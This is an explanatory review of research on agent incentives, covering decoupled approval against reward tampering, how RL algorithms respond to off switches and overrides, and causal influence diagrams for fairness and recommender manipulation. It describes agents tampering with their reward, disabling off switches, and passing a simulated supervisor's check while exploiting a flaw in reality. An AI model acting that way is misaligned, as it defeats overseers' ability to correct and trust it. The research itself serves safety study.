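The approval in these experiments came from a Q-network instead of a person. The network belonged to the agent with secure feedback, which had already learned the task from true rewards. This isolates tampering, because any failure must come from the learning rule or the registers rather than a careless supervisor. It also leaves out the hardest part of using the method, which is collecting approval from people. A person answering one query per second without a break would need more than three years to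 answer 100 million. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithms use data inefficiently, and pointed to other approval methods that had learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Decoupling also makes the supervisor's job harder, because they have to judge actions whose results they never see.

The assumption about corruption would also fail for most real tampering, and Uesato and colleagues said that it does not hold exactly even in REALab. It fails for what they call *self-aggrandising* actions, which raise the score only for queries about themselves. Suppose the corrupting action in the example adds 10 only when the agent asks about that same action. If the agent takes it with probability p, queries about it return 10p on average, compared with a constant 1 for the desired action. The agent therefore learns to avoid tampering if p is below 0.1, but learns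 to tamper more and more if p is above 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspected that decoupled approval can still avoid tampering if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such actions at each step of training, but left the proof to future work.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was giving his own view, welcomed how little the method requires of the supervisor, who has to avoid approving of tampering but doesn't have to recognise it. If the assistant proposes to rewrite the file that holds its ratings, the supervisor only has to see that this would not help the user. Shah objected that REALab resets after each episode, which undoes any tampering. The method discourages the agent from tampering again after it has tried it once by chance, but this doesn't help if the first attempt does permanent damage, as when the agent rewrites the code of its reward function.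 He thought a system that reasons about its actions beforehand might do better, since removing the incentive could then prevent the first attempt too.

Myopic training on approval returned in 2025 with Google DeepMind's MONA.

### When something overrides the agent's action

Decoupled approval deals with interference with the feedback an agent learns from. A supervisor can also interfere with the agent's actions, for example by stopping it before it drives off the road. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines which learning algorithms lead agents to resist such interventions. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford listed the paper among the first four from a working group on causal models of incentives that Carey and Everitt had founded in late 2020.

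Their model, the *modified-action MDP*, adds to an ordinary MDP a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because this function can depend on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other states before letting it continue. It can also represent a safety filter, a broken motor, or a policy that loses precision when engineers compress it to fit on a small chip.

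An agent can get round such modifications in two ways. It can steer the world towards states where they matter less, for instance by hiding from the supervisor or disabling its off switch. Or it can adapt its policy so as not to set them off, for instance by looking harmless under inspection. Which of these an algorithm learns depends on how it estimates the value of the next state:

| Learning rule | What it assumes will happen next | Gets round later modifications | Gets round the present one |
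|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The agent takes its best action | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | The agent takes an action drawn from its own policy | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action that was in fact carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Nothing; it compares whole policies by their total reward | Yes | Yes |

The proof for Q-learning is only a few lines long. After action a is carried out in state s, the algorithm moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

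R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where γ is the weight on future reward and the maximum runs over all actions a′. P_A appears nowhere in this expression. The algorithm therefore converges to the best policy for a world without any modification, provided that every action is carried out in every state often enough. A supervisor who always blocks an action would break that condition. For empirical Sarsa, Langlois and Everitt constructed a case where the equations have no solution at all.

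Leike and colleagues had noticed in 2017 that Q-learning ignored such changes and Sarsa did not. They suspected that this was because Sarsa learns about the policy it is following (*on-policy*), while Q-learning learns about another one (*off-policy*). Virtual Sarsa learns on-policy and still ignores the changes, so this cannot be the explanation. The result is also relevant to Everitt and Hutter's suggestion that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to its reward function. Langlois and Everitt studied changes to actions, not rewards, but Q-learning ignores them because it assumes that its current preferences will determine its next step. A change-ignoring agent makes the same false assumption.

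### A supervisor who runs a simulation

The main experiment, *Simulation-Oversight*, has a flaw in its reward function that the agent can exploit. The agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10 percent of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3, respectively. Before the agent starts the real task, a supervisor simulates its policy and aborts the task, for a reward of −3, if the simulated agent exploits the flaw.

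Each algorithm trained for ten million steps in 100 separate runs and settled on the same policy every time. The last column follows from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and is stopped | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and is stopped | 0.6 |
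| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| *Honest policy* | *Reality* | *Completes* | *Completes* | *1.8* |

Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compared this to a *treacherous turn*, Nick Bostrom's term for when a system cooperates until it no longer has to. The algorithm did not need to model the supervisor, because it found the policy by trying many and comparing their rewards.

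Q-learning earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt called this arguably the best outcome for the supervisor, because the agent keeps getting caught and the flaw in the reward function becomes obvious. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa started with the honest policy because of how the program broke ties, and then learned policies that earned less. This contradicts the common assumption that reinforcement learning always leads towards maximum reward.

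### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also used two of the nine gridworlds that Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) presented in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the path gives a small reward, but after drinking it the agent moves at random 90 percent of the time. Langlois and Everitt shrank the whisky grid and made the random moves lead away from the goal more often, so that drinking was clearly a mistake.

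| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Designers would want "no" in both columns, but no algorithm achieved this. An algorithm that ignores modifications accepts being switched off, but it also fails to protect itself from damage.

The designer can get both right by treating them differently. If the agent records the move it chose instead of the random move it made, the whisky's effect becomes part of how the world works, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. The off switch can remain a modification, which Q-learning ignores. This works only when the change depends on what the agent chooses in its current state, so it would not work for the supervisor in Simulation-Oversight, who looks at how the agent behaves in a different state.

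Langlois and Everitt drew an arrow from the modification to the policy. The later paper *Discovering Agents* (2022) redrew the model so that the agent's decision affects the world only through a separate variable, the possibly overridden action. The new diagram makes clear that the agent cannot see the result of the override before it decides. *Discovering Agents* agrees that an agent that ignores how the override works will usually get less reward.

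These environments are tiny. Simulation-Oversight has only three states in which the agent acts. The algorithms kept a separate entry for each state and action, whereas a large system would use a neural network that generalises between states. The theorems describe what happens after unlimited experience, and the experimental results match them closely.

The results do not cover policy-gradient methods. In another experiment, the agent requested one of three options worth 1, 0 and −1, but the environment was more likely to deliver whichever options the agent's policy made least likely. Evolution strategies learned to request mostly the worst option and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa requested the best one and earned −0.46. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, divided its requests between the best and middle options and earned −0.54. This behaviour matched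 none of the patterns that Langlois and Everitt had analysed, and they left it to future work. PPO and DA-PG are also policy-gradient methods, so the theory could not predict how the agent that had tampered least in REALab would respond to an off switch.

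## 2020–2021: what an agent responds to and what it tries to control

In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) used two examples to show that the 2019 definitions overstate the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour. Under those definitions, a chess program has an intervention incentive on its opponent resigning on the first move, because it would then win immediately, even though none of its moves could cause the resignation. A pilot likewise has an observation incentive for the aircraft's altitude, even if the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair.

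Those definitions concern what an agent would gain from an ability it may not have. Carey and colleagues instead asked which variables an optimal decision responds to and which the agent has reason to control through its decision.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) combined this work with the group's February 2019 paper. It kept value of information and value of control, and added the *response incentive* and the *instrumental control incentive*. The 2020 paper had called the latter a control incentive.

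### Holding chance fixed

Both new concepts compare what happens with what would have happened in the same case if one thing had been different. The 2019 models could not make this comparison, because they gave only the probability of each value of a variable.

Suppose a university tosses a coin for each applicant. One policy admits everyone whose coin lands heads. Another admits men on heads and women on tails. Both give every applicant a 50% chance of admission. But under the second policy, every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their gender had been different and the coin had landed the same way.

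Pearl's *structural causal models* can express this difference because they separate chance from everything else. Each variable V has its own random *noise term* ε_V, independent of the others, and a function that computes V from its parents and ε_V. Together, the functions and the values of the noise terms determine every variable. In the admissions example, the coin is a noise term, and the two policies are different functions of it.

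A *structural causal influence model*, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), adds decision and utility nodes to a structural causal model. The decision has no function until the agent chooses a policy, which computes the decision from the agent's observations and the decision's own noise term. The statistician Philip Dawid had described a similar model in 2002. An older form of influence diagram also used functions, but it supported counterfactual questions only about variables downstream of the decision, while response incentives concern variables upstream of it.

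Write ε for the values of all the noise terms together. Then D(ε) is the agent's decision in that case, and D_x(ε) is its decision in the same case if someone sets the variable X to the value x. To study control, Everitt and colleagues use a *nested counterfactual*, written U_{X_d}, where U is the total utility. It takes three steps to compute:

1. Fix the noise terms and let the agent make its usual decision.
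2. Work out what value X would have had if the agent had chosen d instead.
3. Give X that value, leave the agent's actual decision in place, and recalculate the utility.

The result shows how much of the decision's effect on utility passes through X. Statisticians call this a *natural indirect effect*.

### One lecture, four questions

In Carey and colleagues' running example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well on a test. The lecturer knows how many of the students are graduates, and has also just read the reviews of a recent research paper. Two more variables, the department's admissions target and local sales of cough medicine, help to separate the four concepts. The arrows are:

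- lecture online → attendance → test performance
- lecture online → test performance
- admissions target → graduate students → attendance
- student illness → attendance
- student illness → cough medicine sales
- information links from graduate students and paper reviews to the decision

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the class is equally likely to consist of graduates or undergraduates. The average test score is 40, plus half the attendance percentage, plus 10 if the lecture is online. Attendance is 80 percent, but falls to 50 percent if undergraduates can watch from home. Leaving illness aside, the scores are:

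| Class | Lecture in person | Lecture online |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 80 | 90 |
| Undergraduates | 80 | 75 |

The best policy is to go online for graduates and teach undergraduates in person, which averages 85.

A lecturer who did not know the type of class would do best to go online every time, averaging 82.5 points. The value of information about the type of class is therefore 2.5 points.

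**Value of control.** A lecturer who could fill the class with graduates would average 90, a gain of 5 points.

A variable X has a **response incentive** if, for every optimal policy, there is some case where changing X changes the decision, so that D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε). For example, if someone replaced the graduates with undergraduates, the lecturer would switch from online to in person.

**Instrumental control incentive.** Take a particular set of observations and an alternative decision d. A variable X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy,

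E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

With undergraduates, the lecturer teaches in person and expects a score of 80. If the lecture still took place in person but attendance were 50 percent, as it would be online, the score would be 40 + 25 = 65. Because the two scores differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on attendance.

Each concept has a graphical test. The tests for value of information and value of control are the same as in 2019. Removing the information links from useless observations gives a graph that Everitt and colleagues call the *minimal reduction*.

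| Concept | The graph permits it if and only if |
|---|---|
| Value of information | X is not downstream of the decision, and X is d-connected, given the decision and the other observations, to a utility node that the decision can affect |
| Value of control | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node |
| Response incentive | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision |
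| Instrumental control incentive | The graph has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node |

The lecture graph gives these results:

| Variable | Value of information | Value of control | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Admissions target | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Student illness | Yes | Yes | No | No |
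| Cough medicine sales | Yes | No | No | No |
| Attendance | Does not apply | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paper reviews | No | No | No | No |

The admissions target influences the decision through the number of graduate students, but the lecturer already knows that number, so the target would add no information. Illness matters to the lecturer, who cannot detect it before deciding. Cough medicine sales would reveal an outbreak, but changing the sales would not make anyone healthier. The lecturer can see the paper reviews and might carelessly let them affect the decision, but an optimal policy does not need them.

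Likewise, in the chess case, a resignation that no move can cause has value of control but no instrumental control incentive. In the pilot case, if the sensors are broken, altitude has value of information but no response incentive.

The definition of the instrumental control incentive uses "≠", so the concept also covers influence that the agent would prefer not to have. Suppose the direct benefit of going online is 30 points instead of 10. The lecturer now goes online for undergraduates too and expects 40 + 25 + 30 = 95. If attendance stayed at the level of an in-person lecture, the score would be 110. Attendance therefore has an instrumental control incentive, although the lecturer's effect on it lowers the score by 15 points. In 2015 the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner and his colleagues had proposed a narrower concept, *intention*, which includes only the variables that determine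 what an optimal policy does. Everitt and colleagues considered intention more refined than their own concept, but not properly formalised.

### Why the tests are exact

A graphical test is *sound* if, whenever it rules out an incentive in a graph, no model with that graph has that incentive. It is *complete* if, whenever it permits an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it. Everitt and colleagues proved both properties for all four tests.

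Three of the soundness proofs rely on the fact that some optimal policy ignores every useless observation. To construct one, take any optimal policy and pick one possible value for the useless observations, such as glowing reviews. The new policy always acts as the old one would if the reviews were glowing. Given everything else the lecturer knows, the reviews carry no information about the test scores, so the new policy earns just as much. This already settles value of information. The other three proofs are short:

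- **Response incentive.** If no path leads from X to the decision in the minimal reduction, changes in X never reach the policy that ignores useless observations. One optimal policy that does not respond to X is enough to rule out a response incentive, because the definition requires all of them to respond.
- **Value of control.** Changing how X works does not alter the arrows, so some policy that ignores useless observations is still optimal after the change. If the minimal reduction has no path from X to a utility node, the change makes no difference to what this policy earns. The agent could have earned as much without the change.
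- **Instrumental control incentive.** If no path leads from the decision to X, an alternative decision would leave X as it is. If no path leads from X to a utility node, a different value of X would leave the utility as it is. Either way, the two expectations are equal.

The completeness proofs construct a model for any graph that passes the test. In the model for response incentives, a fair coin S comes up +1 or −1, X is normally 1, and the agent observes W = X × S. Its utility is D × S, where D is its decision. The agent's best choice is D = W, which scores 1 every time. If someone sets X to 0, W is 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the decision no longer depends on the coin and the average of D × S falls to 0. Since D × S was 1 in every case before, the decision must have changed in at least one case, whichever optimal policy the agent follows.

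The same model also works for value of information. For value of control, the switch starts at 0, so the agent's average utility is 0, and turning the switch on raises it to 1. If the path from X to utility does not pass through the decision, a simpler model works, in which every variable on the path copies the one before it. Raising X from 0 to 1 then raises utility by 1.

Copying also shows that a path from the decision through X to the utility is enough to make an instrumental control incentive on X possible. If every variable on the path copies the one before it, the agent does best by choosing 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under a choice of 0, the utility would be 0.

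Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen had tried in 1999 to prove that the test for useful observations was complete. Read literally, their version tests whether an observation adds anything once the agent knows all its observations, including that one. It never does, so the test would reject every observation. They also argued that an observation is needed whenever utility depends on it statistically, but such a dependence may leave the *expected* utility unchanged. Everitt and colleagues described their own proof as, to their knowledge, the first correct one. Two other groups reached the same result independently in 2020, after the DeepMind group's first version was online.

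### Predicting grades

The first of the two main examples in the 2021 paper is a university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. It wants accurate predictions but does not want to treat applicants differently because of gender or race. In this hypothetical case, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the quality of their education, which determines their university grade. Gender affects none of these. The system sees each applicant's gender and high school:

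- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- predicted grade → accuracy
- information links from high school and gender to the predicted grade

High school helps predict the student's grade but gender doesn't, so the minimal reduction removes the link from gender to the predicted grade. The path race → high school → predicted grade remains, so the graph permits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

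For example, suppose two racial groups are the same size. School A takes 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, and the remaining students go to school B. At university, 70 percent of students from school A and 40 percent of those from school B get a high grade. The system, which never sees anyone's race, scores 1 for each correct prediction of a high or low grade, so it predicts high grades for everyone from school A and low grades for everyone from school B. It is right 65 percent of the time. It predicts high grades for 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, but 64 and 46 percent actually get them.

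The redesign in the paper removes the system's access to the high school. The system then has no useful observation downstream of race, so the response incentive disappears. But in the invented example, the system can now only predict a high grade for everyone, and its accuracy falls to 55 percent.

Race had no value of information in the original design, because the high school already provided all the relevant information, but it does in the new design. A system that learned applicants' race would predict high grades for the first group and low grades for the second, and would be right 59 percent of the time. Everitt and colleagues warned that a system could get this information without anyone providing it if another input turned out to correlate with race. Designers can therefore use value of information to spot a problem that the response incentive test will reveal only once the extra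 arrow is in the diagram.

### Response incentives and counterfactual fairness

The fairness example relies on a definition that Matt Kusner and his colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is *counterfactually fair* with respect to an attribute A, such as race, if

Pr(D_{a′} = d | observations, a) = Pr(D = d | observations, a)

for every decision d and every pair of attribute values a and a′. In words, take the applicants with a given record and attribute a. The chance of each decision must be the same as it would have been if their attribute had been a′.

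Kusner and colleagues had shown that a policy can violate counterfactual fairness with respect to an attribute only if the attribute is upstream of the decision. Race and gender are both upstream in the grade example, so a system could be unfair with respect to either. Theorem 14 of the 2021 paper shows when unfairness is incentivised as well as possible. Every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive.

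The two ideas do not match for individual policies. The university that admits men on heads and women on tails responds to gender in every case, yet it is counterfactually fair, because each applicant's chance would have been one half either way. The proof has to deal with such policies:

1. Suppose some optimal policy is counterfactually fair. Changing the attribute then never changes which decisions have a positive chance.
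2. Put all the possible decisions in a fixed order. Define a new policy that always takes the first decision to which the fair policy gives a positive chance.
3. The new policy is also optimal, because an optimal policy gives a positive chance only to decisions that are equally good.
4. The new policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes, so there is no response incentive.
5. Conversely, if there is no response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes. The chances therefore stay the same too, and that policy is counterfactually fair.

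Counterfactual fairness is disputed as a standard. Someone might argue that a university may consider an applicant's high school even though race influences it. Carey and colleagues considered a similar objection using a toy predictor of car accidents. In their example, race affects where people live, and their address affects how many accidents are recorded but not how many happen. Age affects the accident rate, and marital status affects nothing. The predictor sees each person's address and marital status.

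They suggested calling a decision problem unfair only if the attribute has both an observation incentive and a response incentive. Race has a response incentive but no observation incentive, because the address blocks the path. Age has an observation incentive but no response incentive, because the system has no information about it. Marital status has neither. The accident predictor therefore passes the combined test. The grade predictor that uses high schools would also pass, although the 2021 paper treats it as having an incentive to be unfair. That paper links counterfactual fairness to response incentives alone, and leaves to future work a test that distinguishes fair causal paths from unfair ones.

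A response incentive can be desirable for safety. Designers may want a system to respond to its shutdown button, and the test shows whether information about the button reaches the decision in a useful form. But the definition requires only that the decision changes, so a system that hid when someone pressed the button would also be responding to it.

### Recommending posts

The safety example is a system that chooses posts for a social media user and maximises clicks. Its designers want it to match the user's interests, but not to make the user's opinions more extreme so that their clicks become easier to predict. Carey and colleagues took the worry from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that such a system learns to change its users. The diagram has these arrows:

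- original opinions → model of original opinions
- an information link from the model of original opinions to posts shown
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts shown → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts shown → clicks

Every variable except the decision has value of control, even the user's original opinions, which the system cannot affect. This weakness motivated the new concepts. The test for instrumental control incentives identifies only the influenced opinions and the clicks.

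Suppose the system chooses between measured and inflammatory posts. Measured posts leave the user calm, and inflammatory posts make the user angry. Per hundred posts, a calm user clicks on 30 measured posts or 20 inflammatory ones, while an angry user clicks on 50 inflammatory ones. The system shows inflammatory posts and gets 50 clicks. If the user saw the same posts but had the opinions that measured posts would have produced, the system would get 20. The other 30 clicks come entirely from changing the user.

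The incentive needs two arrows, posts shown → influenced opinions and influenced opinions → clicks. Designers can do little about the first arrow, since what people read affects what they think. But they can change the objective so that opinions no longer affect it. In the redesign, the system maximises *predicted* clicks, which a separately trained model computes from the posts and the user's original opinions. The arrows into the utility node are now:

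- posts shown → predicted clicks
- model of original opinions → predicted clicks

Measured posts now score 30 and inflammatory ones 20, so the system shows measured posts. No path leads from influenced opinions to predicted clicks, so the system gains nothing by changing the user. It still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, and therefore looks for posts the user will like. The company gets 30 real clicks instead of the previous 50.

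The redesign closely resembles current-reward-function optimisation, with the user's original opinions replacing the current reward function. Everitt and colleagues also related the example to Russell's prediction that an advanced system would manipulate its objective function or its human overseer. They described this as an instrumental control incentive on the function or on the overseer's behaviour.

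The click model has to predict what the original user would do. Suppose the company trains it on ordinary browsing data, in which most people who see inflammatory posts have already read many others. The model then predicts 50 clicks for inflammatory posts, and the system shows them as before. The diagram still has no path from influenced opinions to predicted clicks, but the incentive on predicted clicks leads to the same behaviour. Carey and colleagues warned that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. They suggested training the model on data from users who each see only one post.

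Removing the incentive also does not guarantee that the user's opinions stay the same. Measured posts may still change them as a side effect that the system neither seeks nor avoids. Everitt and colleagues noted that instrumental control incentives do not cover side effects, even when every optimal policy affects a variable in a particular way. Carey and colleagues later expanded their 2020 paper under a new title and added the *impact incentive*, which covers variables that an agent will affect whether or not it benefits.

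### Two diagrams for the same data

All the tests except the one for value of information depend on the arrows representing real causes. Suppose a variable X always copies the agent's decision, and the utility is 1 when the decision is 1 and 0 otherwise. Two diagrams fit these facts:

- decision → X → utility
- decision → X and decision → utility

Whatever policy the agent follows, both diagrams give the same frequencies for every combination of decision, X and utility. But X has value of control and an instrumental control incentive only in the first diagram, where setting X directly changes the utility. Reversing an arrow can also change the incentives without changing the data. If the agent sees X, Y can have a response incentive when Y causes X, but not when X causes Y.

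Both diagrams in each pair are valid under the earlier definitions of a causal influence diagram that David Heckerman and Ross Shachter gave in the 1990s, which put weaker causal requirements on the arrows. Everitt and colleagues gave these examples in an appendix to explain why they needed a stricter definition. The group's later overview, *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues), mentions a complementary result that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

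The modeller therefore has to know the causal structure in advance. Everitt and colleagues saw this as a problem for all causal models, but thought it less serious here because many of the arrows follow from design choices. A company knows what its recommender receives as input and how it calculates the score, but has to find out by other means whether posts change opinions.

### What the framework does not cover

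The four tests cover problems with a single decision. Everitt and colleagues considered this adequate for supervised learning, for systems that make one choice and immediately receive a reward, and for an agent that chooses its whole policy for a Markov decision process at the start. In the last case, the agent chooses before anything in the episode happens, so nothing in the episode can have a response incentive, even if the chosen policy reacts to it at every step. A modeller can also reduce a problem with several decisions to a single decision by assuming in advance how the agent will make the later ones.

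The tests also do not measure the strength of an incentive. The recommender's diagram would be the same if angering the user gained it one click in a million instead of 30 in a hundred. The tests rely on the diagram's structure, so they can be used without knowing the numbers, and the paper describes this reliance as both a strength and a weakness. A designer choosing between two systems that both permit an unwanted incentive needs a full model to compare them.

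The last limit Everitt and colleagues named is that causal diagrams struggle to express causal relationships that change over time, because the arrows stay the same whatever the agent does. If a robot can unplug a sensor, for example, the sensor affects the reward in some futures but not in others. The modeller has to draw an arrow from the sensor to the reward and represent the change in the function that determines the reward, where the graphical tests cannot detect it.

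## 2021–2026: who extended and used the influence diagrams

The four tests of 2021 cover one agent that makes one decision. A reinforcement learner usually makes many decisions, and often shares its environment with others who also make decisions, such as customers, supervisors or other programs. The researchers who had devised the tests worked on both cases over the next two years. A few outsiders also used the diagrams, mostly for their own purposes.

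The other members of the working group that Carey and Everitt had started in late 2020 came from Oxford and the University of Toronto, according to FHI. In their June 2021 progress report, Everitt and colleagues wrote that, besides closing these gaps, the group planned to apply the incentive concepts to fairness, study influence that arises as a side effect, and clarify what makes something a decision or a utility node.

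They were also encouraged that other research groups had adopted the diagrams, for example to analyse whether an unambitious agent has a reason to break out of its box, to explain uninfluenceable reward learning, and to make agents indifferent to human intervention. The first two projects had ties to DeepMind. Hutter co-wrote the paper on unambitious agents, and Legg, Leike and Orseau wrote the one on reward learning with Armstrong. The work on indifference came from Koen Holtman, whose 2020 and 2021 papers had also shown limitations of the notation.

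### A program for checking diagrams

Until 2021 an analyst had to apply the graphical tests by hand, which is tedious for large diagrams. James Fox, a researcher at Oxford, and his colleagues in the group wrote PyCID, an open-source Python library that automates the work. The user lists the nodes and arrows, and can add probabilities. The program then checks d-separation, applies the incentive tests and computes optimal policies. It can also generate random diagrams, which helps in looking for counterexamples to a conjecture.

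PyCID also handles diagrams with several agents. Oxford and DeepMind researchers Hammond, Fox and colleagues pointed out in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) that plenty of software already existed for games written as tables or trees, but none for games written as influence diagrams.

### Several agents

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced *multi-agent influence diagrams* in 2003. Each decision and utility node belongs to one agent, and each agent maximises its own total utility. Work on these diagrams had relied on the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. A game can have several Nash equilibria, some of them unreasonable. Hammond and colleagues supplied ways to exclude the unreasonable ones.

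The progress report illustrates the problem with a store and a customer. The store sees its stock level and charges full or half price. The customer sees the price, knows how much they want the product, and decides whether to buy it. If the store has too much stock and the customer doesn't buy, the store pays extra rent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full price is 10 and the discounted price is 5. Keen customers, who make up 70 percent of the total, value the product at 12, and lukewarm ones value it at 7. Unsold stock costs an overstocked store 8. Keen customers gain by buying at either price, but lukewarm ones gain only at the discounted price. A store with normal stock therefore earns 7 on average at full price and 5 at the discounted price, so it charges full price. An overstocked store earns only 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 4.6 at full price, which is less than 5, so it gives the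 discount.

Suppose the customer threatens to buy only at half price. If the store believes this, it always charges 5. These policies form a Nash equilibrium, because the store would lose by charging more and the customer never has to carry out the threat. But the threat isn't credible, because a keen customer who faced the full price would be better off buying.

A *subgame perfect* equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring sensible play in every part of the game that can stand alone. Game theorists usually draw games as trees, with a branch for every possible event. The customer cannot tell the branches with high stock from those with normal stock, so no part of this tree can stand alone and the requirement excludes nothing. The influence diagram has no arrow from stock to the customer's utility, so an analyst can work out the customer's best choice at each price without knowing the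 stock, then use that to find the store's best price.

This separation is not always possible. In another example, from Hammond and colleagues, a company's hiring algorithm has data on whether a worker has a degree but not on whether the worker is naturally hard-working. What a degree reveals about a worker depends on which workers choose to study, and their choice depends on whether the algorithm favours graduates, so neither decision can be solved first.

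Hammond and colleagues also defined *trembling hand perfect* equilibria, in which each agent's policy is still a best reply when the others make small mistakes. If the store sometimes charged full price by accident, the customer's threat would turn out to be a bad policy. The researchers proved that these concepts carry over when an analyst converts a tree into a diagram, and that the diagram never needs to be larger than the tree. Trees are still better for some problems in which different events lead to very different later choices.

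A reader of the progress report asked whether every diagram has a subgame perfect equilibrium. The answer was yes if each agent can coordinate its own decisions through a shared random signal, or if agents remember their earlier decisions and what they knew when making them.

### Several decisions

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proved that an existing test for the value of information in diagrams with several decisions is complete, meaning that every observation that passes can be useful in some model. Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen had proved in 2000 that the test never rejects a useful observation, but nobody knew whether it was complete.

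In this test, the analyst checks each information link with the single-decision criterion and removes the useless ones one at a time. Removing one link can make another useless, so they repeat the check until every remaining link passes. The order of removal doesn't affect the result.

For example, a messenger reads a letter and sends a note to a manager, who reads both and then makes a decision. They share one utility, which depends on the letter and the manager's decision, so the diagram treats them as one agent making two decisions. At first the link from the letter to the messenger passes the test, because the note could affect the manager's decision. But the manager has read the letter, so the note adds no information, and the link from the note to the manager's decision is removed. The messenger then cannot affect the utility, so the link from the letter to the messenger is removed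 too.

Proving completeness was harder than for one decision. The earlier proof made an observation valuable by rewarding the agent for matching it. With two decisions this can fail, because a later decision may be able to match the observation unaided. Van Merwijk and colleagues got round this by making the later decision reveal what the earlier one did. A simplified version of their construction adds two sealed envelopes to the example, each containing a random 0 or 1:

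1. The letter names one of the envelopes.
2. The messenger chooses which envelope to open for the manager.
3. The manager names an envelope and states its contents. They earn 1 if the contents are right and another 1 if the envelope is the one named in the letter.

A messenger who has read the letter opens the right envelope, and the pair score 2. A messenger who hasn't read it opens the wrong envelope half the time. When that happens, the manager does best to name the right envelope and guess its contents, which earns 1.5 on average. The overall average is then 1.75, so letting the messenger read the letter is worth 0.25, even though the manager reads it too. For larger diagrams, the proof builds a tree of such arrangements, one for each information link involved, and solves them from the last decision to the first.

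The theorem applies to *soluble* diagrams, in which the decisions can be ordered so that the best rule for each can be found without knowing the rules for earlier ones. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions meets this condition. The theorem does not cover the value of remembering one's own past decision. The test may keep a link from an earlier decision to a later one, but an agent that can choose its best first move in advance learns nothing by observing that move later.

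Van Merwijk and colleagues applied the test to an assistant that receives an order from a person at every step, and to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In both cases they confirmed that observing the person can be valuable, which earlier researchers had claimed without a general test. They added the test to PyCID but left value of control and the two newer incentives for future work. Designers still have to reduce a problem to a single decision to check whether an agent has a reason to manipulate its user over many steps.

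### An objective that ignores one path

The 2021 paper showed that a recommender system can gain by changing its users' opinions, and it proposed one redesign. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned that redesign into a general method for agents that act over several steps.

The method is for what they call *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are one example, since few people would trust a company to rank them. The price of a share is another, because the law may forbid an agent from influencing it deliberately. The designers leave the reward function alone and change how the agent evaluates its actions:

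1. They choose a default way of acting, such as a policy they trust.
2. The program predicts how the delicate variable would develop under that default.
3. The program scores each possible action with the delicate variable kept on this course, while everything else responds to the action.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

In the diagram, this cuts every path from the decision to the delicate variable, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it.

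In the worked example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short way, beside a river. The agent can take the long way, try the short way, or push the person into the river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
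| Push | Person falls in, reward 0 | Reward 0 |

An ordinary agent pushes the person and then takes the short way, for a reward of 10. The new objective treats the person's position as delicate, so the program keeps that position at its present value when it evaluates a plan. In that evaluation, a push followed by the short way earns nothing because the person is still on the path. The long way earns 1, so the agent takes it.

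A designer could get the same result here with a large penalty for pushing. The method is meant for cases where nobody can write the right penalty. The agent can also still respond when the delicate variable changes for some other reason. For example, if the person is already in the river, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, but the objective gives the agent no reason to pull the person out, because it ignores the agent's effects on the delicate variable, good or bad.

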